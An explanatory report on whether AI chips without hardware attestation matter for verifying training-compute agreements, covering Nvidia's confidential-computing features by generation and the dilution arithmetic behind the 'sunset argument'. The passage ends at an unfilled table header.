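# AI chips that cannot attest, and how fast they stop mattering

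## Why chips that cannot attest matter for claims about training runs

In hardware attestation, a computer chip issues a signed statement of its identity and of the firmware or software it runs, which an outsider can check. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) governance want to use attestation to check developers' claims about training large AI models, for example that a training run stayed under an agreed amount of computing power or used only declared hardware. Many chips in today's data centers cannot attest, and others have the feature switched off by their owners. Together, these chips are the legacy stock. According to the sunset argument, a common reply to this problem, nobody needs to check the legacy stock because new chips will soon make it a negligible part of the computing power that matters.

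### Accelerators and how to count their work

An AI accelerator is a processor specialized for doing many simple arithmetic operations in parallel, which is most of what training or running an AI model involves. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and Google and Amazon design their own. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research institute Epoch AI, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by late 2025. One chip is far too slow to train a leading model, so developers link thousands of them in a data center with fast networks and divide the work. Each chip handles part of the data or part of the model and passes its intermediate results to the others. The largest projects use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Proposals for verification concentrate on hardware partly because, as *Technical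 Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) points out, frontier development needs a great many accelerators, and they come from a highly concentrated supply chain.

Two similar abbreviations measure different things. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, is a speed, and describes a chip or a data center. FLOP, without the "/s", is a total, and describes a finished job such as a training run. A simple product connects them:

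training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × time

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. A study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, written for the European Commission, covers both this hardware-based estimate and a parameter-based one, which starts from the model's size. Regulators are interested in the total because it is a rough proxy for what a model can do.

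Chips differ in speed, so a plain count of them can mislead. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, converts counts into H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. "8-bit" refers to the precision of the numbers, and halving the precision usually doubles the speed.

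The H100-equivalent unit is based on paper specifications and leaves out memory and the links between chips. These omissions matter most when a finished model is in use. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a finding that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. An old chip is probably less useful for that kind of work than its H100-equivalent rating suggests.

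### How a chip attests

Attestation is part of confidential computing, a set of hardware features that isolate and encrypt a workload while it runs. Chipmakers developed these features largely for cloud customers who do not want to trust the machine's owner with their data. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes Nvidia's version, and *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) gives a general account. Attestation has four steps.

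1. During manufacture, the maker fuses a secret key into the chip. Every chip has a different key.
2. When the chip powers on, it measures its firmware, the low-level code that operates the device. To measure here means to compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. The chip stores the fingerprints in a protected register. A companion feature, secure boot, blocks any firmware that lacks the maker's signature.
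3. On request, the chip puts the fingerprints and details of its hardware into a report and signs it. The signing key is an attestation key, which the fused key certifies. The request normally includes a fresh random number that the chip must sign too, so that an operator cannot pass off an old report as a new one.
4. The outsider compares the fingerprints with those of genuine firmware, and checks the signature against a chain of certificates that ends with the maker's own. Without that chain, Gloria Z writes, "all we know is that some key signed the hash."

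These checks show an outsider that a genuine chip with known firmware was running when it signed, but not what program it ran. For that, Nvidia's system also needs a host processor with its own confidential computing features, whose report covers the software present at launch. Neither the chip's report nor the host's includes a running total of the arithmetic done. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing an extra processor beside each accelerator to provide this count. The extra processor would issue receipts stating how many FLOP each device contributed to a given result, and other processors could add up the receipts.

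An attestation report is also weaker evidence when a well-equipped adversary holds the chip, since Nvidia's design, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, is not meant to defend against sophisticated physical attacks.

### What the reports leave open

Suppose an international agreement caps training runs at 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a developer declares a run on 50,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilization. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so the declared run uses roughly 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is under the cap. Assume that all 50,000 chips attest, that they also produce receipts tying each chip to the run (which present chips cannot do), and that every signature is valid.

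If the developer also uses 20,000 H100s with attestation switched off, in the next hall or in another country, they contribute another 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP when run at the same rate for the same 90 days. The true total is then about 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which breaks the agreement. The 50,000 reports are still true and unchanged, because each covers only the chip that signed it. Attestation can prove that a chip was present, but not that no others were used. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates OpenAI's computing capacity in 2025 at 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so 20,000 chips would not be conspicuous at a large company.

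Harack, Trager and colleagues describe the same asymmetry more generally in *Verification for International AI Governance*. A state can show that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but it would struggle to produce convincing evidence that it lacks one.

Chips that cannot attest can contribute to a training run without a network connection to the attested ones. A training run takes in data from outside, and Petrie and Aarne warn that the results of other computations can enter disguised as such data. The 20,000 chips might have trained an earlier version of the model, or might run another model to generate text for training the new one. European Commission guidelines count the compute used to generate such text towards a model's training compute, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

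Petrie and Aarne suggest two defenses that assume trusted monitoring hardware. An auditor could inspect incoming data and vouch for its origin, or the system could delay the data. A delay of seconds might be enough against chips working in parallel, but a run split into successive stages would require a delay of months. With a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP per workload and a three-month wait between workloads, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 30 months. These defenses protect the compute count for the declared run, but they do not address a second run carried out entirely on chips that cannot attest. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion report on treaties, acknowledges this as an obvious limit of verifying only some data centers.

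Verification therefore means checking the declared uses of computing power and also checking that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centers, in hidden ones or on large scattered collections of chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats these two tasks separately.

For known data centers, the second part depends on compute accounting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes the method. The operator adds up all declared and verified uses and compares the sum with what the hardware could have done. If C is the work that all the chips could have done in a period and V is the work that inspectors have verified, undeclared work cannot exceed C − V. In practice, the totals are hard to reconcile. Chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so an operator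 might declare a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵.

Counting a developer's chips limits how much work it could be hiding. If delivery records show that the developer in the example owns 70,000 H100s, the hidden work is at most what 20,000 chips can do. Harack and colleagues similarly argue that a state's computing power is finite, so the more of it the state accounts for, the less it can be using in secret. They add that secret chip production would make any such calculation misleading.

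A chip that cannot attest adds to C, but attestation can never add its work to V. An owner who uses 20,000 old chips for weather simulations leaves no record, and neither does an owner who uses them for a forbidden training run. If the chips can attest, an inspector can demand the reports and treat a refusal as a warning. This is an improvement, but it would not close the gap even if every chip in the world could attest, because someone would still have to know how many chips exist. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* raises the possibility that states let some chips "go missing" and divert them to a secret data center.

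### The premises of the sunset argument

If inspectors cannot bring C − V down to zero, they can ask whether it is small enough to ignore. The sunset argument is that, for the legacy stock, it soon will be. It has four premises:

1. From some date on, new accelerators can attest, and their owners keep the feature on.
2. The world's total computing power grows so fast that chips from before that date soon make up a small share of it.
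3. The old chips also leave service, as they fail or as their owners replace or scrap them.
4. What remains cannot do anything that matters.

By this reasoning, verifiers can leave the remaining old chips unchecked. Petrie and Aarne reason similarly when they estimate how long new security hardware would take to replace older accelerators.

The second premise depends on the first, since every new chip that does not attest joins the legacy stock. If the first holds, the second has good support. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and it estimates that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the world total even if no chip ever wore out. This effect, called dilution, reduces the old chips' share even though they are all still running. Retirement, the subject of the third premise, is the removal of chips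 from service. Dilution and retirement are easy to confuse because old chips drop out of frontier training runs, the largest of their time, fairly quickly, but Epoch AI notes that they remain in wide use afterwards.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which does not follow from the other three. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. One percent of that, or 150,000 H100s, would perform about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilization, more than twice the cap in the example above.

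### Three yardsticks for "small"

Whether the remainder is small depends on what it is compared with. Discussions of old chips use at least three comparisons, and each gives a different result for the 20,000 chips in the example that cannot attest.

Chips that cannot attest make up about 0.13% of the world's 15 million chips. This share falls whenever anyone buys new chips, even if nothing happens to the old ones. It indicates how much of the world's computing power a verifier has failed to account for, but it is a poor guide to what someone could do with that power.

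The 20,000 chips are far from negligible compared with the largest training run. In a July 2026 summary by Epoch AI, the largest run with a known total was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The chips could do a quarter of that in 90 days, or all of it in about a year. (Training at 16-bit precision would take about twice as long.) But Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued from the Grok 4 figure, the same 90 days of work would equal 5% of the largest run after one year and 1% after two. The comparison with the largest run is the relevant one for claims about competition, such as a claim that no rival is secretly keeping pace with the leaders.

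The third yardstick is absolute capability, meaning what the chips can train or run regardless of what anyone else owns. A stock of 20,000 working H100s performs 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, whether in 2026 or 2030. Better algorithms can produce more capable models from the same amount of computation, and Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic premise, that such progress may be rapid. An aging stock of chips could therefore become more dangerous even as its share of the world total shrinks towards zero. Claims that nobody has trained a model with a specific hazardous ability depend on absolute capability, as do caps set at a fixed number of FLOP.

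The proposals do not all use the same test for when old chips stop mattering. Petrie and Aarne use a relative standard, estimating how long it takes for old accelerators to stop being useful for frontier development. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* aims to leave so little unverified computing power that hardly anyone could gather enough for dangerous development, which is an absolute standard. A stock of old chips can therefore be too outdated for frontier development but still large enough to supply the computing power for dangerous development.

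## Which accelerators cannot attest, and which have the feature switched off

Nvidia's data center GPUs have had the hardware for attestation since the Hopper generation, whose first chip, the H100, reached the market in late 2022. Earlier chips, including the V100 (Volta, 2017) and the A100 (Ampere, 2020), cannot attest. The generations after Hopper are Blackwell, which includes the B200 and B300, and Rubin, which followed in 2026. On chips that can attest, owners decide whether to turn the feature on, and for several years Nvidia supported it only on single chips or single servers.

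### Nvidia chips before Hopper

Nvidia's 2024 announcement of general access to confidential computing describes the H100 as the first GPU to support it. Before the H100, only AMD's and Intel's central processing units (CPUs) had such features, according to *Nvidia Hopper H100*, a reference page from Edgeless Systems, which sells confidential computing software. If an owner says a hall is full of V100s or A100s, an inspector cannot use attestation by the chips to check the claim.

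A chip without attestation can still have secure boot. The maker signs the firmware with a private key, and the chip checks the signature with the matching public key, stored in its read-only memory. This makes it hard for an owner to install altered firmware, such as a version that reports a false serial number. An inspector who has examined an A100 by hand and found it genuine can therefore be fairly confident that Nvidia wrote its firmware.

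Secure boot gives a remote inspector much less assurance than attestation does. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, traces the difference to the keys. Secure boot relies on a public key that nobody must be able to overwrite, and the chip stores no secret. Attestation requires a private key inside the chip to sign reports, and anyone who extracts that key can forge them. Possessing a public key proves nothing because anyone can have it, and an ordinary program could answer a query with "A100" and a serial number just as a real server would. Secure boot also doesn't show which of the maker's signed firmware versions is running, and an old version may have known flaws.

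Nvidia tried to build a partial form of confidential computing on Ampere. Its GPUs could already play copy-protected films while keeping the decrypted video in a region of memory that other parts of the chip could not copy out. Engineers adapted this method to computation, and Microsoft tested it with selected Azure cloud customers. It could keep data secret, but not code, and it could not guarantee that either remained unaltered. Nvidia called it Ampere Protected Memory so that customers would not confuse it with full confidential computing.

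### What Hopper added

Nvidia's engineers requested the hardware needed for attestation late in the H100's development. That hardware is built on a root of trust, a small part of the silicon that all later checks depend on. Each H100 also has its own fused key and a certificate from Nvidia, and users can check online whether Nvidia has revoked the certificate.

The second addition is measured boot. The H100 has dedicated storage for 64 measurements, and a new measurement extends the earlier value in its slot instead of replacing it. Code that loads late therefore cannot erase the trace of code that loaded before it. Measuring every register and all of the memory would be impractical, so Nvidia measures the firmware and a selection of important registers. It publishes the correct values with each release of the driver or the card's firmware, and a clean report shows only that the measured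 parts match those values.

When its protected mode is on, the H100 blocks the CPU and neighboring GPUs from accessing a region of its memory. Only the chip's copying engines can move a program's data out of this region, and their hardware encrypts the data first. The program on the CPU runs in a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the CPU shields from the server's own operating system. The CPU and GPU exchange encrypted data through a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary shared memory. This design needs a CPU with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV technology, which can host such a virtual machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a faster route for Blackwell that encrypts traffic on the connection itself and avoids the buffer, but the CPU has to support it too.

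### Proving identity with the protected mode off

The key, the certificate and the measurements establish what the chip is and which firmware it runs, while the closed memory and the encryption keep outsiders, including the machine's owner, from accessing the workload. An H100 has its key from the factory whether or not anyone turns on the protected mode, so it could in principle prove its identity without the closed memory or the encryption.

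In the abstract of a conference talk, Nvidia engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) describe the company's work to extend attestation beyond confidential computing to "fleet intelligence" and to out-of-band attestation, in which requests go through a separate management channel instead of the server's main processor. Cloud companies can also use identity checks on their own. In *Inference Provider Platform Requirements on GB300 NVL72 for NCPs*, Nvidia asks its cloud partners to run hardware attestation on each node before it joins a production cluster, but marks this item "SHOULD" and others "MUST".

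Proof of identity would help an inspector count chips. Using Nvidia's delivery records, the inspector could send each listed chip a fresh random number to sign and check which ones respond. This would make the estimate of C, the work that all the chips could have done, more reliable. It would not increase V, the work that inspectors have verified, because a chip's identity and firmware do not reveal what program it is running. For claims about training runs, a chip with its protected mode off therefore still counts as legacy stock, even if it can prove that it is a genuine H100.

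A dishonest operator might also forward the inspector's question to a genuine chip in another building and return that chip's answer. Nertney and Gilson list such relay attacks and swapped components among the reasons for binding separate parts into one trusted system. Software that checks a chip's location must solve the same problem, because the location it receives could belong to a different chip.

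### Turning the mode on, and what it costs

The protected mode is optional. On an H100, an administrator turns it on or off by changing a control bit in the card's permanent memory, either with an Nvidia program or through the management channel, and then resetting the GPU. The reset wipes the GPU's memory, and the setting survives later resets. A third, developer setting keeps the encryption but allows access to the performance counters that programmers use for tuning. The attestation report shows when the developer setting is in use, so an operator cannot pass it off as the full mode.

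The server needs preparation too. Lenovo Press instructs administrators to enable the required security options in the server's BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine. Nvidia's *Supported Platforms*, which covers one way of running the mode, lists specific AMD and Intel processors and a minimum version of the operating system's kernel. Every GPU in the server must be in the protected mode, and all must be assigned to the same virtual machine. So an owner cannot reserve two of a server's eight GPUs for work that inspectors want to check and leave the other six as they were.

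The earliest H100 buyers could not turn on confidential computing mode at first, because Nvidia sold the chip for months before releasing an early version of the software in July 2023. The general release followed in 2024 and supported only one GPU at a time.

Nvidia measured the slowdown on a Blackwell server, the HGX B300, in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. It ran a 397-billion-parameter language model with the mode on and off, at seven levels of demand and two input lengths. With the mode on, the server produced 1.0% to 7.5% less text per second, and about 4% less on average. The losses were larger with short inputs than with long ones, where the largest was 3.6%. Nvidia advertises up to 98% of unprotected performance, but only two of the fourteen combinations reached that level.

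The causes of the slowdown are fairly well understood. The delays come from encrypting each instruction that the CPU sends to the GPU and from moving data between the two. On early H100 systems, the CPU's encryption speed limited that traffic to about 4 gigabytes per second. The GPU still does arithmetic and accesses its own memory at full speed, so jobs that do a lot of arithmetic on little incoming data slow down the least.

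Nvidia tested only the use of a finished model, on one type of server, so the result is a weak guide to training. A training run does a lot of arithmetic per instruction, which should reduce the loss, but its servers also exchange results constantly, and the test included no such traffic. If training lost 4% of its performance, the run on 50,000 H100s in the earlier example would lose the equivalent of 2,000 chips.

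Owners have further reasons to leave the mode off. According to Nvidia's operations guide, it blocks developer tools such as Nsight Systems, which programmers use to find out why a job is slow, and some functions of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, do not work. In its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, Nvidia also advises owners of eight-GPU Hopper servers to avoid one firmware version because a GPU might lose its connection during startup. A developer that trains in its own data center has little commercial reason to accept these drawbacks, since it does not need protection from an outside operator.

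This evidence does not show how many chips have the mode on. Nvidia's support pages show what customers can run, but customers do not have to report what they choose. Most owners probably leave the mode off, but this is an inference from its late arrival, its drawbacks and its limited use to anyone who owns the building where the chips are housed.

### From single chips to racks

A large training run needs chips that can work together, and chip generations differ a good deal in how well they allow this. In the H100's single-GPU mode, each virtual machine has one GPU, and other GPUs cannot access its protected memory. The GPUs therefore cannot use NVLink, Nvidia's fast direct connection between them. The mode suits a small model that fits on one chip but is of little use for training a large one.

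Nvidia later added a mode called Protected PCIe for Hopper servers with eight GPUs. It assigns all eight GPUs and the four switches connecting them to one virtual machine. The mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs, but not traffic over NVLink. According to Nvidia's announcement of general availability, dropping the NVLink encryption improved performance, and the attestation now covers the switches as well as the GPUs. The mode requires the drivers for CUDA 12.8 or newer and, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, an air-cooled server of one particular design. Someone with physical access could in principle tap the unencrypted links. That would matter more to a customer with secret data than to an inspector who wants to know which chips took part.

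Blackwell followed the same sequence, starting with single chips. Nvidia's release notes (2025) list the single-GPU mode for the B200 in August 2025. Nertney and Mandakolathur's paper from the same month describes a mode that covers up to eight Blackwell GPUs and also encrypts NVLink.

Eight chips are still a tiny part of a frontier training run. The 50,000 H100s in the example would fill 6,250 servers, each with its own virtual machine and set of reports. Those reports would establish that each server was genuine and properly configured, but not that the servers were working on the same model. That would take further evidence, such as the compute receipts that Petrie and colleagues propose. Nertney and Gilson mention an Nvidia solution for confidential computing across several nodes, but they still call it a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as a single system.

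#### Grace Blackwell racks

The GB200 NVL72 and GB300 NVL72 each connect 72 Blackwell GPUs in one rack. Their host processor is Grace, Nvidia's Arm-based CPU, which does not support Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, the counterpart to Intel's and AMD's protected virtual machines. According to a reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?*, Nvidia fixed the design of Grace before Arm had finished the standard. The GH200, which pairs a Hopper GPU with a Grace CPU, has the same limitation. The GPU has the hardware for confidential computing, but its host cannot provide the protected virtual machine that the usual setup needs.

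Nvidia's public statements about the Grace Blackwell racks are hard to reconcile. In another forum thread, *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, a customer learned that Nvidia's small desktop computer does not support the feature. The reply said this limit applied to the desktop's GB10 chip, not to all Grace Blackwell chips, which implies that the large racks had better support for it. But in late November 2026, Nvidia's *Supported Platforms* page for protected containers (packaged applications) listed no Grace or Rubin systems.

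On October 21, 2026, Nvidia extended confidential computing to Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks and to two Rubin servers, the HGX Rubin NVL8 and the DGX Rubin NVL8, according to Sina's Chinese news report *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). The same day, Nvidia launched Confidential Bare Metal, a version for developers who rent whole servers and run them without a virtual machine. Google Cloud was extending its support to machines with GB300 NVL72 racks. Bare-metal operation does not require a protected virtual machine, so it may be how Nvidia gets around the missing feature in Grace, but Sina's report does not specify which version works on which rack.

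If that is the explanation, the new support is less useful to an inspector than it sounds. According to Nvidia's documentation, this version's trusted zone excludes the owner of the infrastructure but includes the tenant's host software and administrators. An AI developer that rents a rack is therefore protected against its cloud provider, but an inspector checking the developer's claims needs protection against the developer, which runs the host. Attestation might still identify the software the developer started, but the inspector would have to trust the developer's administrators not to interfere afterwards. The virtual-machine version is better suited to verification because it isolates the workload from the host's privileged software.

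#### Vera Rubin racks

The Vera Rubin NVL72 replaces Grace with a new CPU, Vera. Nvidia's product page describes the whole rack as one security domain covering 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them, and VentureBeat reports that it is the first rack-scale platform with confidential computing across all of these parts. A run on 50,000 Rubin GPUs would need about 700 such domains, compared with 6,250 for the same number of H100s. Customers can already rent the racks. *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* (Patrizio, 2026) reports that the cloud company CoreWeave had them by October 1, 2026. Attested hardware for very large systems has therefore been on the market for only a few months, and customers still choose whether to turn confidential computing on.

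### Versions for the Chinese market

After the United States restricted exports of advanced chips in 2022, Nvidia sold modified versions of its chips in China. The A800 and H800 are versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links between chips, and the later H20 is a Hopper chip with much less computing power. Nvidia's driver notes group the A800 with Ampere and the H800 with Hopper, so the A800 belongs with the chips that cannot attest.

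It is less clear whether the H800 and H20 can attest. They probably share the H100's security hardware, but Nvidia can disable a feature on particular versions of a chip. *Supported Platforms* lists the H100 and H200 but neither of the Chinese versions. This is weak evidence that they cannot attest, because Nvidia might omit a product it no longer sells widely. In 2024, a customer asked on Nvidia's forum whether the H20 supports confidential computing. An inspector with one H20 could test this by turning on confidential computing, requesting a report and checking whether the signature leads back to a valid Nvidia certificate. Until someone does this, a cautious verifier would count both chips as unable to attest.

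### Accelerators from other makers

Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium, AMD's Instinct and Huawei's Ascend are the main alternatives to Nvidia's GPUs. Edgeless Systems describes the H100 as the first AI accelerator of any kind with comprehensive confidential computing. If this is correct, designs that were on sale before late 2022, such as Google's TPUv4 and AMD's MI250, belong with the A100. (The word "comprehensive" leaves room for a chip that could prove its identity and do nothing more.)

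To place a newer design in the same scheme as Nvidia's chips, a verifier would need evidence from its maker showing whether each chip has its own secret key, whether outsiders can request reports and check the certificates, and how many linked chips the protection can cover. The host's security features do not show what the accelerator can do. AMD, for example, makes CPUs with protected virtual machines, but an Instinct accelerator attached to one would still need its own key and its own encryption. Ruiloba Portilla notes that no universal attestation protocol exists, so inspectors would need different tools for different makers.

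Even a technically sound attestation report may not be trusted, because it relies on a certificate from the chip's maker. When Nvidia certifies a chip in another company's data center, the maker and the operator are different parties. But Google both designs the TPU and trains its own models on it, so if Google vouched for its TPUs, an inspector would be relying on the company under inspection, unless an independent body had supervised the keys from the factory onwards. The same would be true of Amazon when it trained its own models on Trainium. Between states, trust is also a political problem, since the American government might not accept a certificate from Huawei, nor the Chinese government one from Nvidia.

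The blogger elsiejang1 points out in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that a model's protection from theft depends on the least secure chip and data center in use. Claims about training have the same weakness, because a developer with several kinds of chips who wanted to hide a run would put it on the ones that cannot attest.

### Classification by chip family

The table sorts the chips by what an inspector could expect from them in December 2026. "No capability" means the chip cannot produce a signed report of its identity and firmware. "Usually off" means the chip has the hardware to produce one, but the mode is optional and most owners probably leave it off. "Usable at cluster scale" means Nvidia supports the mode across a full rack of linked GPUs as one unit, although the owner still has to turn it on.

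| Chip family | Class | Largest protected unit | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100, A100, A800 | No capability | None | None that affect the class |
| H100, H200 in eight-GPU servers | Usually off | 8 GPUs, with unencrypted NVLink | How many owners use the mode; its cost in training |
| GH200 | Usually off | None with the usual virtual machine, because of the Grace CPU | Whether the bare-metal version covers it |
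| H800, H20 | Unsettled; count as no capability | Unknown | Whether Nvidia left the feature enabled |
| B200, B300 in eight-GPU servers | Usually off | 8 GPUs, with encrypted NVLink | How many owners use the mode; its cost in training |
| GB200, GB300 racks | Usually off; Nvidia extended support in October 2026 | Unknown | Which version of the mode works, and whether it suits inspectors |
| Rubin in eight-GPU servers | Usually off; Nvidia extended support in October 2026 | Unknown | How many owners will use the mode |
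| Vera Rubin NVL72 racks | Usable at cluster scale | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | How many owners will use the mode; how to link reports from many racks |
| TPU, Instinct and Ascend designs from before late 2022 | Probably no capability | None | Whether any can prove identity alone |
| Newer TPU, Trainium, Instinct and Ascend designs | Unclassified | Unknown | Individual keys, access for outsiders, and who certifies the maker |

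## How fast new chips dilute the old stock

The second premise of the sunset argument is that new chips soon reduce the old ones to a small share of the world's computing power. This depends on how fast total computing power grows and how many chips count as old. Researchers have measured the growth fairly well, but the size of the old stock depends on the definition used. In late 2025, Nvidia chips without attestation hardware made up about 2% of the computing power that the main public database covers. If chips that have the hardware but with attestation switched off also count, the old stock could have been nearly all of that computing power.

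### The share formula

Suppose that on some starting date every accelerator in the world is legacy stock, with a combined computing power of K. Every chip sold afterwards can attest, and its owner keeps the feature on. The world total grows by a factor of g each year, so after t years it is K × g^t. Old chips retire at a constant rate d, which leaves K × exp(−dt) of the original computing power in service. Dividing what is left of the old stock by the new total removes K:

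legacy share after t years = exp(−dt) / g^t

If legacy chips are only a fraction s of the total on the starting date, the result must be multiplied by s. The table gives the legacy share assuming no retirement (d = 0) and a starting share of 100%.

| Yearly growth factor g | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | Time to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 30% | 9.2% | 2.8% | 0.8% | 3.9 years |
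| 2.5 | 40% | 16% | 6.4% | 2.6% | 5.0 years |
| 2.0 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 6.6 years |
| 1.5 | 67% | 44% | 30% | 20% | 11.4 years |

The last column comes from solving the formula for time:

t = ln(s / target share) / (ln g + d)

Each tenfold reduction in the old stock's share takes equally long. At g = 2.5, the share falls from 100% to 10% in 2.5 years and to 1% in another 2.5 years. A verifier who makes the threshold stricter by a given factor therefore has to wait a fixed number of extra years.

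Retiring old chips has little effect when growth is fast. At g = 2.5, ln g is about 0.92, so a retirement rate of 0.1 (roughly a tenth of the old stock each year) shortens the time it takes the old stock's share to fall to 1% from 5.0 years to 4.5. At g = 1.5, the same rate shortens it from 11.4 years to 9.1.

The formula also requires sales of legacy chips to stop completely on the starting date. If a fraction f of all new computing power still cannot attest, or has the feature off, the share without retirement becomes:

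legacy share after t years = f + (1 − f) / g^t

The last term shrinks towards zero, leaving f. If a tenth of new computing power stays outside attestation, the legacy share never falls below 10%, however fast the industry grows.

### Ampere and Volta as test cases

Newer chips have already diluted Nvidia's older generations. An earlier Epoch AI data series estimates each generation's installed computing power, measured at 16-bit precision, through the end of 2024. Epoch divided Nvidia's data center revenue among chip types in the proportions it saw in known computing clusters, then converted the revenue into chip counts and subtracted estimated failures.

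| Last quarter of | Ampere (FLOP/s) | All Nvidia chips (FLOP/s) | Ampere's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7.4 × 10²⁰ | 8.5 × 10²⁰ | 87% |
| 2023 | 8.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 62% |
| 2024 | 8.2 × 10²⁰ | 3.9 × 10²¹ | 21% |

Over the two years, the total grew 4.6-fold. With a starting share of 87% and no retirement, the formula predicts a final share of 19%, close to the 21% in the data. The actual share was higher because Nvidia kept selling A100s during 2023, which slightly increased Ampere's own computing power.

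Volta, the generation before, was diluted in the same way. Its share of Nvidia's installed computing power fell from 95% in the third quarter of 2020 to 12% at the end of 2022, though its absolute computing power was about 10²⁰ FLOP/s on both dates.

Dilution also reduced Ampere's share much more than failures did in the second half of 2024, after Ampere's computing power had peaked. The share fell from 38% to 21% in those two quarters. Failures removed about 8% of Ampere's computing power, which alone would have lowered its share only to about 35%, and new chips caused the rest of the fall.

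Epoch AI based the failures in this series on an assumed average life of five years, midway between published estimates that differ by a factor of three, rather than on observed failures. When the researchers assumed three years instead, they got a total of about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for all Nvidia chips at the end of the series, which implies that fewer A100s survived. The series therefore cannot establish that nearly all A100s were still running in 2024, but it does show that the share would have fallen sharply even if they were.

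Epoch AI also observes that a generation tends to fall below half of the installed total about four years after its introduction. Nvidia is still selling the generation for most of that time, so the decline seems slow next to the formula. Under the formula, a share halves in ten months when the total grows 2.3-fold a year, as in this series. Dilution reaches full speed only when sales of the old generation end, so the launch date of a better chip is a poor starting point for the sunset argument.

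### Growth in sales and growth in the stock

Two recent estimates of growth seem to disagree. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. In October 2026, Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimated about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Most of the difference comes from the periods the two figures cover. Both describe the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, but the January figure includes 2023, when H100 sales took off and quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold. The October figure starts after that surge, so it better reflects the present. Growth appears to have slowed further since 2024, but according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, this slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia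 had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips as of its fiscal quarter ending in July 2026, according to Epoch AI.

The January figure is probably also a little too high. The data for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin only in 2024, so these companies seem to enter the market all at once. Epoch AI considers the effect minimal because the missing companies accounted for less than 10% of production at that time. But in its own table, they supplied a quarter of the computing power sold in the first three months of 2024.

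The formula uses the growth rate of the stock (all the chips in the world), which can differ from the growth rate of sales. If sales grow by the same factor every year for long enough, the stock grows by that factor too. When sales growth slows, the stock grows faster than sales for a while, because the existing stock is still small compared with a year of new sales.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the global stock tripled during 2025, and that 2.7 times as much computing power was installed that year as in 2024. The stock reached about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 13 million were sold that year. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times as large, or about 33 million, the stock will grow 2.6-fold to 53 million. Another year of the same sales growth would multiply the stock by about 2.5.

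The most recent measurement, in Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, is consistent with this, with 8-bit computing capacity growing 2.6-fold in a year. A growth factor of 2.5 is therefore reasonable for the formula in late 2026, and 3.3 is out of date. Using 2.5 instead of 3.3 adds more than a year to the time the old chips' share takes to fall from 100% to 1%.

### The size of the stock in late 2025

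The best public source for the number of chips is the quarterly sales table that Epoch AI published in January 2026. It covers the start of 2022 to late 2025, though the last quarter is incomplete, and its entries total about 18.1 million H100-equivalents. The better-known figure of "more than 15 million" dates from the database's release on January 8, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The table includes estimates generated later that month.

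The table below groups the entries by the classes described earlier. The last column adds each group to the ones above it.

| Group | Chips sold | H100-equivalents | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
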